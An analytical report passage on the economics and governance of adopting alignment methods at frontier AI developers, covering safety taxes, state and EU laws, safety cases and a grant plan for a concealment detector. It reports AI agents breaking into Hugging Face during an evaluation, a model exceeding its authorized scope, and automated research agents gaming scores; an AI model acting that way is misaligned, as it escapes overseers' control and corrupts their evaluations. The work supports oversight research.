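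| AI Cyber Challenge | Maintainers of open-source software | Through an adviser | No, but release was compulsory | Systems released and real flaws found |

None of the programs began with a public commitment from a frontier developer to try the results in production. That is less surprising for XAI and GARD, which were meant for military users and started before today's developers became so important. The lack of a commitment matters more for the Alignment Project, because several of its funders could test a grantee's method on their own models.

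The programs that produced results could pass them on without a frontier developer's consent. GARD could hand its tests to another part of the Pentagon, and the AI Cyber Challenge could send repairs to software maintainers. Some alignment research could also be used this way. For example, AISI could use a new method for detecting deception when it evaluates models, even if no developer adopted the method. But a new optimizer or post-training method can be used on the most capable models only if their developers adopt it.

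## The argument that alignment methods would face the same gap

ARPA results often stop at the prototype because the organizations that could use them lack a reason, the money or the authority to do so. The case for expecting the same of publicly funded alignment methods rests on four premises:

1. Many alignment methods work only if someone applies them while training or running a frontier model.
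2. Only a few developers can do that.
3. A developer adopts a method only when its own benefit exceeds its cost.
4. For some important methods it does not, although society would gain.

If all four are true, publicly funded methods of that kind will stop at the prototype stage unless somebody changes what the developer gains, pays or is required to do.

### Where the argument comes from

Researchers have made parts of this argument for years. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) uses Christiano's idea of a safety tax, the extra cost of deploying an AI system aligned with human values instead of an equivalent unaligned one. Developers who don't bear the full risk of misalignment may spend too little on safety and too much on performance to be first. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), drawing on Askell and colleagues, describes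 the result as a collective action problem. Most AI developers may prefer a low-risk approach, but if one company takes more risk to get ahead, the others face pressure to follow.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, come closest to making the whole argument. They examine which of seven alignment techniques would fail under each of seven conditions, one of which is that developers won't or can't bear the safety tax. They expect private developers to refuse expensive methods for fear of falling behind, and suggest that publicly financed projects with substantial resources may be better placed to pursue them. But unless a public project trains frontier models itself, it still needs a company to use the methods it develops.

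None of the four premises mentions public money, and a method funded by a charity would face the same developers. Public funding matters because public funders look for work that companies neglect. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Improving human feedback accounted for 39% and interpretability for 24%. Only 3% were about systems designed to be safe from the start, 1% about deliberately misaligned models for testing safety techniques, and none about the risks of AI systems interacting with each other.

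Delaney and colleagues then considered what companies stood to gain in reputation, regulatory compliance and better products. They concluded that those last three research topics might progress slowly without money from governments, charities or universities. A funder who acts on this finding avoids paying for work that companies would do anyway, but also chooses the topics that companies have the least reason to take up afterward. The forecast was partly wrong, since Anthropic has since trained misaligned models for research.

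### Evaluations, audits and open models

The first premise is false for the many alignment methods that need no control over a training run. Researchers can query a released model, study one whose weights are public, or audit a model for a government.

However, an evaluation only finds a problem, and if a model's weights are private, only the developer can fix it through training. Evaluators also increasingly need access before release. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some of them want outside testing during training. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluator Apollo Research, said that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm."

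Events in July 2026 support him. The evaluation nonprofit METR reported in August that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. The agents could cause harm without any customer using them. An auditor who wants to catch such behavior early needs the developer's permission, but this should be easier to get than a change to the training.

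Audits can also face an ordinary funding gap. Another evaluator told Axios that a responsible test of whether a model can exploit unpublished software flaws would require buying information about them. One flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, partly because the Russian and North Korean governments bid up the price. Ten would cost up to $1 million, which is more than most grants from the Alignment Project.

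The first premise is strongest for methods that change what a model learns. For example, *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes adding synthetic data to a model's pretraining data to give it better tendencies before post-training begins. A university can try this on a small model, but only the developer can add the data to the pretraining of its next frontier model.

### Few developers to persuade

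Having few possible adopters helps because an inventor can learn what each developer needs, and one enthusiastic employee at each company may be enough to get a method tried. ARPA-E's battery companies, by contrast, had to win over investors, manufacturers and many customers.

The disadvantage is that each refusal matters more. Suppose five frontier developers each have an independent 50% chance of adopting a method. The chance that at least one adopts it is 97%, but the chance that all five do is only 3%. The drone sensor from the earlier sections would succeed with one army as a customer, but a method to prevent a catastrophe has to cover every model that could cause one, so the 3% may be the more important figure.

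Uneven adoption can do harm. If only careful developers adopt an expensive method, they may lose customers and money to careless ones. A cheap method doesn't carry this risk, which gives inventors another reason to care about cost.

### Whether safety pays for itself

Whether the third premise is plausible depends on what counts as a benefit. It is too cynical if only profit counts. Delaney and colleagues note that the founders of all three companies they studied were partly motivated by reducing large-scale risks from AI. But counting anything the company's leaders care about makes the premise almost true by definition. A more useful reading includes profit, reputation, legal risk and the leaders' own concern about harm. The company's total benefit, counted this way, can still be far smaller than the benefit to everyone else.

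Employees within a company may also disagree about the risk of misalignment. In *Ten people on the inside*, Shlegeris (2025) imagines ten employees who worry about catastrophic misalignment at a developer that largely ignores it. They have little money or influence, so they can introduce only measures that are cheap, need little compute and make little work for their colleagues. The company would reverse anything else. These employees face an authority gap, which they have a better chance of overcoming with a method that needs fewer resources.

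The main objection to the fourth premise is that unsafe products sell badly. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) compares AI with aircraft. If nobody could build planes that reliably stayed in the air, people would stop flying, so there wouldn't be constant crashes. Few people would buy a cleaning robot that killed their cat, either. Reinforcement learning from human feedback fits this pattern, because it began as a safety technique and spread as a way to make models more helpful.

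This works best when the customer can see the failure and suffers from it. A programmer who pays for a coding assistant will notice if its code doesn't work. But if a model would seek power only in rare circumstances, its customers have no reason to leave until the harm occurs, and most of the victims may not be customers. A related concern in the same work on power-seeking AI is that dangerous agents may be much easier to build than safe ones, and that developers may misjudge them or have reasons to deploy them anyway.

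The evidence that developers turn down worthwhile methods is weaker than the theory. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues from theory that a developer gains no protection by waiting if disaster is equally likely whoever finishes first. As evidence that companies are minimizing safety spending, it cites major laboratories that closed their safety teams. But researchers from a closed team can continue their work elsewhere in the company, and a closure doesn't show that the company refused a particular method.

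Strauss and colleagues argue that business incentives increasingly shape companies' research priorities. Only 4% of the corporate papers in their data dealt with high-stakes topics such as persuasion, misinformation, and medical or financial uses. But the figure for universities was just 6%, so commercial pressure is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Dung and Mai's estimates of the safety tax show which methods are most at risk.

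| Method | How it works | Expected safety tax |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback from people or AI | Training rewards answers that a person or another model approves | Low, and it improves the product |
| Weak-to-strong generalization | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | Low |
| Representation engineering | Researchers alter the internal activity linked to a concept such as honesty | Low to moderate |
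| Debate | Two models argue before a judge | Uncertain |
| Iterated amplification | People split hard tasks into easy ones for weaker AI systems, then train a stronger system on the results | High, because people must split up every task |
| Scientist AI | The system explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals | High, because it would probably be less capable |

These estimates are judgments, not measurements. Dung and Mai know of no leading model trained with iterated amplification, and they give no example of a developer rejecting a method because of its cost after it had worked in a frontier model. Such an example would be the most direct evidence for the fourth premise. The estimates could also change. Debate would become much cheaper if an AI could replace the human judge, or if a small amount of debate training proved enough.

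### Paused training and a shelved release

In 2026 developers gave up time and sales for safety. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning for its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). The Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI had again paused training of its latest models. Later that month Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. Anthropic also paused its riskier reinforcement learning tasks for several weeks that summer.

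These decisions are good evidence that a developer will sometimes accept delay for safety. But in each case the company was responding to an incident or a failed test. Another attack could have driven away customers or led to lawsuits or new regulation, so the company had its own reasons to stop. A company may be much less willing to pay for protection against a failure that nobody has seen yet.

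The incidents probably also increased demand for some outside methods. A technique that reliably kept agents within their authorized scope would have been very valuable to OpenAI in September 2026, when the lack of one was delaying a product. It might have attracted little interest a year earlier. Public funders can't predict such incidents, but they can have methods ready when one happens.

Anthropic's February 2026 policy change points the other way. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. Yet it did pause some training that summer. A company may be willing to stop for a few weeks to fix a known problem but refuse to promise an open-ended pause that would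 let a rival overtake it. The fourth premise is therefore most plausible for methods that would put a developer behind its rivals for a long time.

### A week's delay on a $1 billion training run

The online essay *Reshaping the AI Industry* asks whether developers would adopt a trick that solved alignment but needed 10% more compute. The adoption condition p × b > c + d, from the section on the valley of death, helps answer such questions.

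Suppose a method adds 2%, or $20 million, to the cost of a $1 billion training run and delays the model's release by a week, which costs the developer $100 million in lost sales. The method displaces nothing, so d is zero and the total cost is $120 million. The developer thinks the method has a 50% chance of working and would gain $150 million if it did. The developer's expected benefit is $75 million, so it declines to use the method. If society as a whole would gain $1 billion from a working method, society's expected benefit would be $500 million.

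The table changes the method's costs and leaves the expected benefit at $75 million. Sums are in millions of dollars.

| Version of the method | Compute | Delay | Total cost | Adopts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% more compute, one week's delay | 20 | 100 | 120 | No |
| The same, but a public funder pays for the compute | 0 | 100 | 100 | No |
| 2% more compute, three days' delay | 20 | 43 | 63 | Yes |
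| 2% more compute, no delay | 20 | 0 | 20 | Yes |
| 5% more compute, no delay | 50 | 0 | 50 | Yes |

Delay is the deciding factor here. Cutting it to three days would persuade the developer to use the method, but paying for the compute would not, even though it would use more than half of the Alignment Project's £27 million (about $36 million). An inventor might shorten the delay enough by designing the method to run alongside safety tests that the developer already carries out before release. Better evidence could also persuade the developer, but it would have to make the developer more than 80% sure that the method worked.

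The result depends on the assumption that a week's delay costs $100 million. If it cost less than $55 million, the developer would adopt the original method, though delay would still cost more than compute as long as a week cost more than $20 million. Extra compute can also cause delay. On a fixed number of chips, 2% more compute would add two days to a 100-day run, and at the assumed rate those two days would cost about $29 million, more than the compute.

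Much of the cost of delay comes from competition. Suppose that $70 million of the $100 million is business lost to rivals that release their models first. If every developer used the method and accepted the same delay, none would lose that business, and the cost to each would fall to $50 million. Each would then gain from adopting the method, though none would adopt it alone. The collective action problem can therefore block a method even when its benefit to the developers themselves would cover its cost.

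### How methods differ from hardware

The delays that stop many DARPA and ARPA-E projects are much less of a problem for alignment methods. An alignment method doesn't need a factory like the one Natron couldn't finance, and a developer's engineers can often copy a published training method in weeks. *Alignment Pretraining*, for instance, needs no new algorithm or model design. Developers also don't have to wait almost two years for a budget, as a military service does.

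But a method that anyone can copy is hard to sell. Investors paid for Fervo's drilling because they hoped to share in its profits. Investors have little reason to pay for the engineering that turns a published alignment method into something a developer can rely on, since every developer could then use it for free. That leaves the work to developers or the public, and developers will do it only if they want the method.

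AI models also go out of date before a grant ends. A military radar can stay in service for years, so a sensor designed for it will probably still fit when the money arrives. Between February and August 2026, Anthropic published safety findings on Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.8. A researcher who began a 24-month project in February would have planned it around a model that was superseded within months. Even a sound method may need testing again on newer models by the time the project ends, and the grant may not cover that work.

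According to *On closed-door AI safety research*, developers can read outsiders' papers, but outside teams have to guess what developers have already done. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* adds that AI companies increasingly do safety research themselves instead of leaving it to universities. A university team may therefore spend a year on a problem that a developer has already solved. An inventor working for the Army can at least read a formal requirement, even if it is badly written.

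### Alignment research by AI agents

Developers may have less need for outside inventors if AI agents can devise alignment methods. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) explains that automating this work is appealing because AI models already help to develop their successors, and alignment research has to keep up.

The experiment Anthropic published in August 2026 is strong evidence that agents can do some of this work. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner assigned a team of five agents to each of ten alignment failures. For up to 48 hours, each agent repeatedly proposed a method, used it to train a small model for about 30 minutes, and sent the model to a separate program for scoring. Each agent cost roughly $4 an hour, so five agents would cost about $960 for the full 48 hours, not counting the computers used for training.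 A human researcher paid $150 an hour would cost $1,200 for one eight-hour day.

The comparison with people gave the agents an advantage, because the 28 human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of about 150 attempts. The agents' methods may also have had more side effects than the headline finding suggests. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that clearly reduced a model's capabilities, but their tests could detect only large losses. All ten winning methods lowered the models' scores for following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points.

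A second test came closer to production. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of its alignment training. The best set, with about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score. The released Opus 4.8 reached 72% after full alignment training. But Chen and colleagues based this comparison on the same score the agent had been trying to raise, so the result may exaggerate how well its data would work elsewhere. They also did not test whether the improvement would survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks.

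These results make it less valuable for outside researchers to invent post-training fixes for failures that existing benchmarks already measure. Outsiders can use similar agents, since Anthropic has released its software and *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) had released an earlier agent for the same purpose. But a developer can run these agents on models that outsiders can't train.

Other outside research may become more valuable. The agents relied heavily on published work. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, a technique from a 2023 paper. When Chen and colleagues removed the initial literature review, the share of the safety gap that the agents closed fell from 29% to 21%. The researchers ran each version only once, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The agents' use of published work still suggests a new way for publicly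 funded research to reach a developer, because an agent can find a paper and try its method without an employee to champion it. People at the company still decide what goes into production.

The agents also needed benchmarks to work toward, so they can't make progress this way on a failure nobody knows how to measure. Publicly funded researchers could contribute by designing new tests. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) argues that a better understanding of alignment will help people judge solutions that AI systems propose. That judgment will matter more if agents cheat. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents retraining the same model in the hope of a luckier score. An independent body would be a more credible judge of such work than the company that wants to release the model.

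### Which methods the argument covers

The four premises together apply to a narrower group of methods than alignment research as a whole.

| Kind of method | Needs a developer's cooperation? | Does the developer gain enough? | Likely to stop at the prototype? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of released or open models | No | Not relevant | No, if somebody pays for them |
| Audits during training | Yes, for access | Often, if they can prevent an incident | Less likely |
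| Training methods that improve the product | Yes | Usually | No |
| Cheap training methods with little commercial benefit | Yes | Depends mainly on delay | Uncertain |
| Methods that cause long delays or make models much less capable | Yes | Rarely, unless rivals use them too | Yes |

The Alignment Project's grants fall into different rows. Silverstein and Ganguli's optimizer would be easy to justify if it trained models as quickly as today's optimizers, but very hard if it added weeks to a run. Scientist AI belongs in the last row if LawZero wants it to replace today's models. But Dung and Mai point out that it could also serve as a guardrail for other AI systems, and a developer could add a guardrail without giving up its best model.

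A method that stops at the prototype may still be useful. Dung and Mai recommend keeping some methods in reserve in case today's training begins to produce problems it can't fix, such as models that resist being shut down. But the reserve is useful only if somebody keeps testing it on newer models, which a grant with a fixed end date doesn't pay for.

The methods most likely to stop at this gap are also the ones that differ most from those in use. According to Dung and Mai, training on human feedback, training on AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalization would fail under almost all the same conditions, because they depend on the same basic way of training. If all three fail together 10% of the time, adding a method that fails in the same cases would leave the risk that every method fails at 10%, while adding one that fails equally often but independently would cut it to 1%.

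## What funders and governments can do to get methods adopted

A funder can close a funding gap by paying to test an alignment method on larger models. If there is a demand gap because no developer wants to use the method, another research grant won't help, and the remedy is to give developers more to gain from using it. The remedy for an authority gap is to give someone the power to insist that developers use the method.

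### Grants for tests on large models

Most alignment grants pay for work on small models. A late-stage grant would pay for engineers and computing time to try a promising method on models near the frontier. ARPA-E's SCALEUP program funds a similar stage of development for energy technology.

Suppose a method for reducing deception works on a model with 30 billion parameters, and the funder wants to try it on a model ten times larger. At invented prices, renting 1,000 chips for 30 days at $2.50 an hour each would cost $1.8 million, and four engineers for a year at $400,000 each would cost another $1.6 million. The total, $3.4 million, is more than twice the largest ordinary Alignment Project grant.

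Natron's closure shows the weakness of such grants, since a demonstration does not create customers. A funder can reduce this risk by asking a developer for a commitment before paying for the work, such as an engineer's time or a promise to repeat a successful test on the developer's own model. Larger tests help most when a developer's main doubt is whether the method works. In the earlier example of a $1 billion training run, the developer had to be more than 80% sure the method worked, so a test that raised its confidence from 50% to 70% would not have changed its decision.

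The funder should also publish the failures, because otherwise another team may repeat a failed test. Lowry reports that the National Academies gave ARPA-E similar advice about projects that missed their milestones.

### Public computers and models

A government can also provide the computers directly. A public computing center could do for alignment researchers what the Utah FORGE test site did for Fervo.

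*Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* (Klyman, Bao and colleagues, 2024) described how far universities had fallen behind companies in access to advanced chips. Academics who had any typically had between one and eight. Princeton announced a purchase of 300 in the same week that Meta announced a purchase of 350,000. But Switzerland's national supercomputing center offered academics more than 10,000, and the United States had begun a pilot of a shared National AI Research Resource.

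With 10,000 chips, the center could test many post-training methods on large open models, but it would struggle to test a change to pretraining at full scale. Under American state laws, a model is "frontier" if its training used more than 10²⁶ operations. If each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, 10,000 of them would need about 290 days to reach that number. A post-training experiment that used 1% as much computing would take about three days.

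A government that trained its own frontier model could adopt alignment methods without asking a company, but it would need far more money. Klyman and colleagues put the computing cost of Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023 at almost $200 million, more than five times the Alignment Project's fund. A public model might also quickly fall behind commercial ones. It could still be good for testing methods, but most people would go on using models that companies control.

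### Choosing problems with developers

GAO's study of DARPA suggests looking for demand before a program starts. A funder can do this by asking developers which failures they can't fix, how they would test a solution, and what side effects they would not accept. It can also pay for researchers to spend six months working at a developer, where they could win the internal support that inoculation prompting had from the beginning.

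Developers may choose problems they would have paid to solve anyway. Suppose a company plans to spend $5 million on reducing sycophancy, and a public fund then pays for the same work. The company can move its $5 million to another product, and the public has bought almost no additional safety research. This risk is greatest for topics that Delaney and colleagues found companies already studying heavily, such as human feedback.

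A funder can limit the problem by having independent researchers choose the topics, including some that developers neglect, while developers advise on what would make a result usable. The funder could also ask each company to contribute staff or computing time, since a company that contributes nothing probably doesn't want the method much. No arrangement removes the problem entirely, because only the company knows what it would have funded alone.

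Researchers who move into companies may not come back. Klyman and colleagues reported that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs in 2020 went to industry, and that research scientists at companies such as Meta earned about three times as much as an average computer science professor. A researcher who stays at a company can help adoption by championing the method there, but the public loses an independent expert. The funder might therefore pay universities to hold a job open for the researcher.

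### Purchasing conditions and prizes

Governments can also make a method more valuable to a developer by refusing to buy AI systems trained without it. The California order that helped create Fervo's market is a precedent from energy policy. A prize, or a promise to pay for any method that passes a stated test, leaves more of the risk with the developer.

The $1 billion training run shows how large these incentives may have to be. The method's cost exceeded the developer's expected benefit by $45 million. A government contract that required the method would close the gap if it earned the developer more than $45 million in extra profit. A prize paid only if the method worked would have to exceed $90 million, because the developer put the chance of success at 50%.

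Part of the prize money for a costly training method should go to a developer that uses it, perhaps after a year of production use. Rewarding only the inventor would produce more prototypes and leave the developer's costs unchanged. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge could pay only the inventors because the resulting repairs were easy to adopt. An independent body should keep the test questions secret so that nobody can train a model to pass the test.

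A developer could satisfy a purchasing condition by building a special version for the government and leaving its public model unchanged. To prevent this, the contract would have to cover the training of the main model, and a single agency may not spend enough to get the developer to agree. Several governments buying together would have more influence.

It may also seem wrong to pay rich companies to make their products safer. If adopting a method left each of five developers $45 million worse off, compensating them all would cost at least $225 million. A rule that delayed all five equally could get the method adopted without payment, because each developer would gain from it once none lost business to faster rivals.

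### What the laws require

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring a result. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them and assess and reduce "systemic" risks. They can follow the EU's code of practice or show compliance another way. Under the code, a developer sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and should not proceed with a model that fails them. The European Commission can ask for further safeguards if an evaluation raises serious concerns. Neither the Act nor the code prescribes a particular alignment method. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could begin fining these developers in August 2026.

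California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws based on a common template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). California's law already applies. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on January 1, 2027, but the main duties in the Illinois law begin in 2028. OpenAI responds to both the European and Californian rules with a single document that it wrote itself, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which shows how much room those rules leave companies.

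The Senate-passed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires companies that train frontier models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The act lists ten topics for the framework, including how the company handles the risk that a model will get around oversight during internal use, but it does not name any alignment method.

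Every year an independent auditor must check whether the company has complied. Suppose a company promises in its framework to examine each new model with a certain lie detector. If it skips the examination, the auditor can report a violation. But the auditor can't demand a lie detector that isn't in the framework. The company can also drop the promise later, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

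Fines are capped at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. At the earlier rate of $100 million per week of delay, $3 million is the cost of about five hours. The fine alone would not persuade a company to accept a costly method, though a published finding that the company had broken its own safety rules might do it more damage.

The framework must also describe how the company incorporates national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". This clause could help outside inventors, because the company would find it harder to ignore a method that a respected standards body recommended, though the act still wouldn't compel the company to use it.

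Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) finds no equivalent audit requirement in California or New York. But NPR Illinois' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports that New York requires one audit when a developer first becomes large enough for the law to cover it.

TechNet, a technology industry group, objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. The bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, answered that specialist firms and large accounting firms could already do the work. But these firms still lack an agreed measure of whether an alignment method is good enough.

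### The dispute over state and federal rules

As of December 2026, no federal statute overrides these state laws. A December 2025 executive order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws, but an executive order cannot repeal them. The original version of the FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would have barred states from imposing new requirements on developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting.

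Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and the bill's Democratic author, Lori Trahan, is rewriting it. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that her new outline would keep stricter state laws in force. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) adds that the new version would require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Trahan's Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes, and the bill must be reintroduced in the new Congress.

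Purchasing conditions may be less exposed to this dispute. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), even the original bill let states set rules for their own purchases.

### Evaluators, safety cases and shared standards

GAO responded to the authority gap in defense by suggesting more central power over budgets, but the canceled experimentation fund, RDER, showed the limits of such power. Similarly, an AI regulator might force a developer to install a method, but the developer's engineers would have to maintain it.

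In September 2026, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators "permanent, employee-level access", and OpenAI agreed to match the commitment. These evaluators could notice that a developer has ignored a useful method or lost interest in a safeguard, but they can't make it change course. They could also help inventors, but only if the companies let them report which methods had failed and why.

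OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes requiring developers to have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It treats full safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting, as a longer-term goal. Bu Shuqing (卜), in the Chinese news report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, writes that under the proposed review someone from another team would write a dissenting report, and senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, could each veto the run.

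Giving the head of safety a veto would reduce an authority gap inside the company. It could also create demand for alignment methods. If a reviewer refuses to approve a run without better evidence that the model is not hiding its actions, a method that supplies that evidence becomes valuable. If delay costs $100 million a week, a method that saves two weeks would be worth $200 million.

The guidelines also recommend hiding a model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders and storing records of agents' activity so that nobody can alter them, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. By November, OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could advance to the next stage.

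The company still sets these rules itself, and its own executives decide whether the argument is good enough. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that existing work on safety cases for alignment has significant limitations compared with practice in other safety-critical industries. Zvi Mowshowitz doubted in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that OpenAI's proposal would be sufficient, but thought it would be a huge improvement if the company fully carried it out. Giving outside auditors the evidence and the dissenting report would make the process more credible.

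Shared standards could stop careful companies from losing business to careless ones. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies plan to launch a standards body by early 2027, without government oversight. Its proposed tasks include supporting testing and accrediting auditors, according to Li Jia's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. Accreditation would partly answer TechNet's complaint. But Meta is not expected to take part at first, so it could still gain if the other three accepted a delay.

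The table shows what each measure can require.

| Measure | A particular method? | A result? | Disclosure? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | No, though regulators can ask for further safeguards | Yes, developers must reduce systemic risks | Yes, largely to regulators | In force |
| California law | Only what the developer's framework promises | No fixed result | Yes, to the public | In force |
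| New York law | Only what the developer's framework promises | No fixed result | Yes, to the public | Begins January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois law | Only what the developer's framework promises | No fixed result | Yes, with yearly audits | Begins January 1, 2027; framework and audits from 2028 |
| Embedded evaluators | No | No | Access for evaluators | Voluntary promise |
| OpenAI's safety cases | Some training practices | Enough evidence to satisfy the reviewers | To reviewers and auditors | Company policy, still developing |

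### The danger of fixing a weak method in law

None of these laws names a method, for good reason. If a legislature had made inoculation prompting compulsory in early 2026, soon after Anthropic reported using it, developers would have had to keep using it until the legislature amended the law, despite the method's mixed results in reinforcement learning and its conflict with a training monitor.

Laws change much more slowly than models. Illinois's governor signed the state's act in July 2026, about 18 months before the first audits can begin. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that Utah legislator Doug Fiefia objected at a December panel to a proposed three-year limit on state AI laws because "three years is a lifetime in AI." The same objection applies to a law that prescribes a training technique.

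However, a vague duty lets a developer choose whatever method costs least. A better compromise would be a law that requires a result, such as a low rate of concealed actions, with a technical body maintaining the test for it. The body could list methods that have passed independent trials, and developers would have to use one of them or publish a reason for using something else. Each listing would expire after a year unless the method passed again on newer models. This approach depends on a good test, so it would not work for a failure that nobody can measure.

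### Which measure fits which gap

| Measure | Funding gap | Demand gap | Authority gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late-stage grants | Yes | Only if better evidence would change the developer's mind | No |
| Public computers | Yes | Only if better evidence would change the developer's mind | Only for a publicly controlled model |
| Joint choice of problems | No | Yes | Partly, by finding a champion |
| Purchasing conditions | No | Yes | Partly, by giving managers a reason to agree |
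| Prizes and purchase promises | Partly, if investors trust the promise | Yes | No |
| Duty to reduce risk | No | Yes, by adding legal risk | Partly |
| Published frameworks and audits | No | Slightly | Partly, by enforcing the company's promises |
| Embedded evaluators | No | Slightly | Partly, by exposing neglected methods |
| Safety cases | No | Yes, if the method helps a run to continue | Yes, if safety staff have a veto |

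### A worked plan for one grant

Suppose a university team has built a detector that reads a model's internal activity and raises an alarm when an AI agent hides an action from its user. The detector works on an open model with 8 billion parameters. A public funder has $3 million and two years to find out whether it can work in production.

The funder first chooses an adopter. It approaches developers that already monitor their agents, since the detector would add to their existing system. It picks one whose monitoring team can lend an engineer and whose manager controls the computing budget. A government testing institute agrees to be a second user, so the detector will have some value even if the developer refuses it.

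Demand for such a tool may grow. In its latest policy proposal, OpenAI proposes that the first shared safety check examine how well people can monitor a model, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary.

Before the award, the funder, the university and the developer agree on a pass mark. The detector must catch at least 80% of concealed actions and raise no more than one false alarm in 10,000 honest sessions. The second number matters because concealment is rare. Suppose 100 out of a million sessions contain it:

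| False alarm rate | Real cases caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real | Review time at 15 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 80 | About 10,000 | Under 1% | About 2,500 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 80 | About 100 | 44% | 45 hours |

A detector with the higher rate could look impressive in a paper and be useless to the people who have to check its alarms.

The developer also promises to run a production test if the detector passes, and to explain its decision in writing afterward. It does not promise to keep the detector, because the test may reveal a good reason to reject it.

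| Months | Work | Condition for continuing | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | The team tests the detector on open models of three sizes | Performance doesn't fall sharply as models grow | $0.5 million |
| 7–9 | An independent group tests it on new tasks and tries to fool it | It meets the agreed pass mark | $0.3 million |
| 10–15 | Two researchers join the developer and adapt it to the current model and its successor | It passes on both models without slowing them noticeably | $1.2 million |
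| 16–18 | The detector runs silently on a sample of customer sessions | Reviewers find real problems that other monitors missed | $0.4 million |
| 19–24 | The detector can pause an agent in a small share of sessions | The developer decides whether to keep it | $0.6 million |

The funder reserves the full $3 million at the start, so the team doesn't have to wait for another grant after a successful trial. If the detector fails in month 9, the remaining $2.2 million goes to another project. The university keeps the right to publish the results after a short delay to protect details that would help someone evade the detector.

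During the silent trial, the reviewers also check a random sample of sessions in which the detector raised no alarm, so that they can estimate how many concealed actions it missed as well as count its false alarms. If the live test succeeds, the developer assigns an engineer to retest the detector on every new model and pays for that work from month 25.
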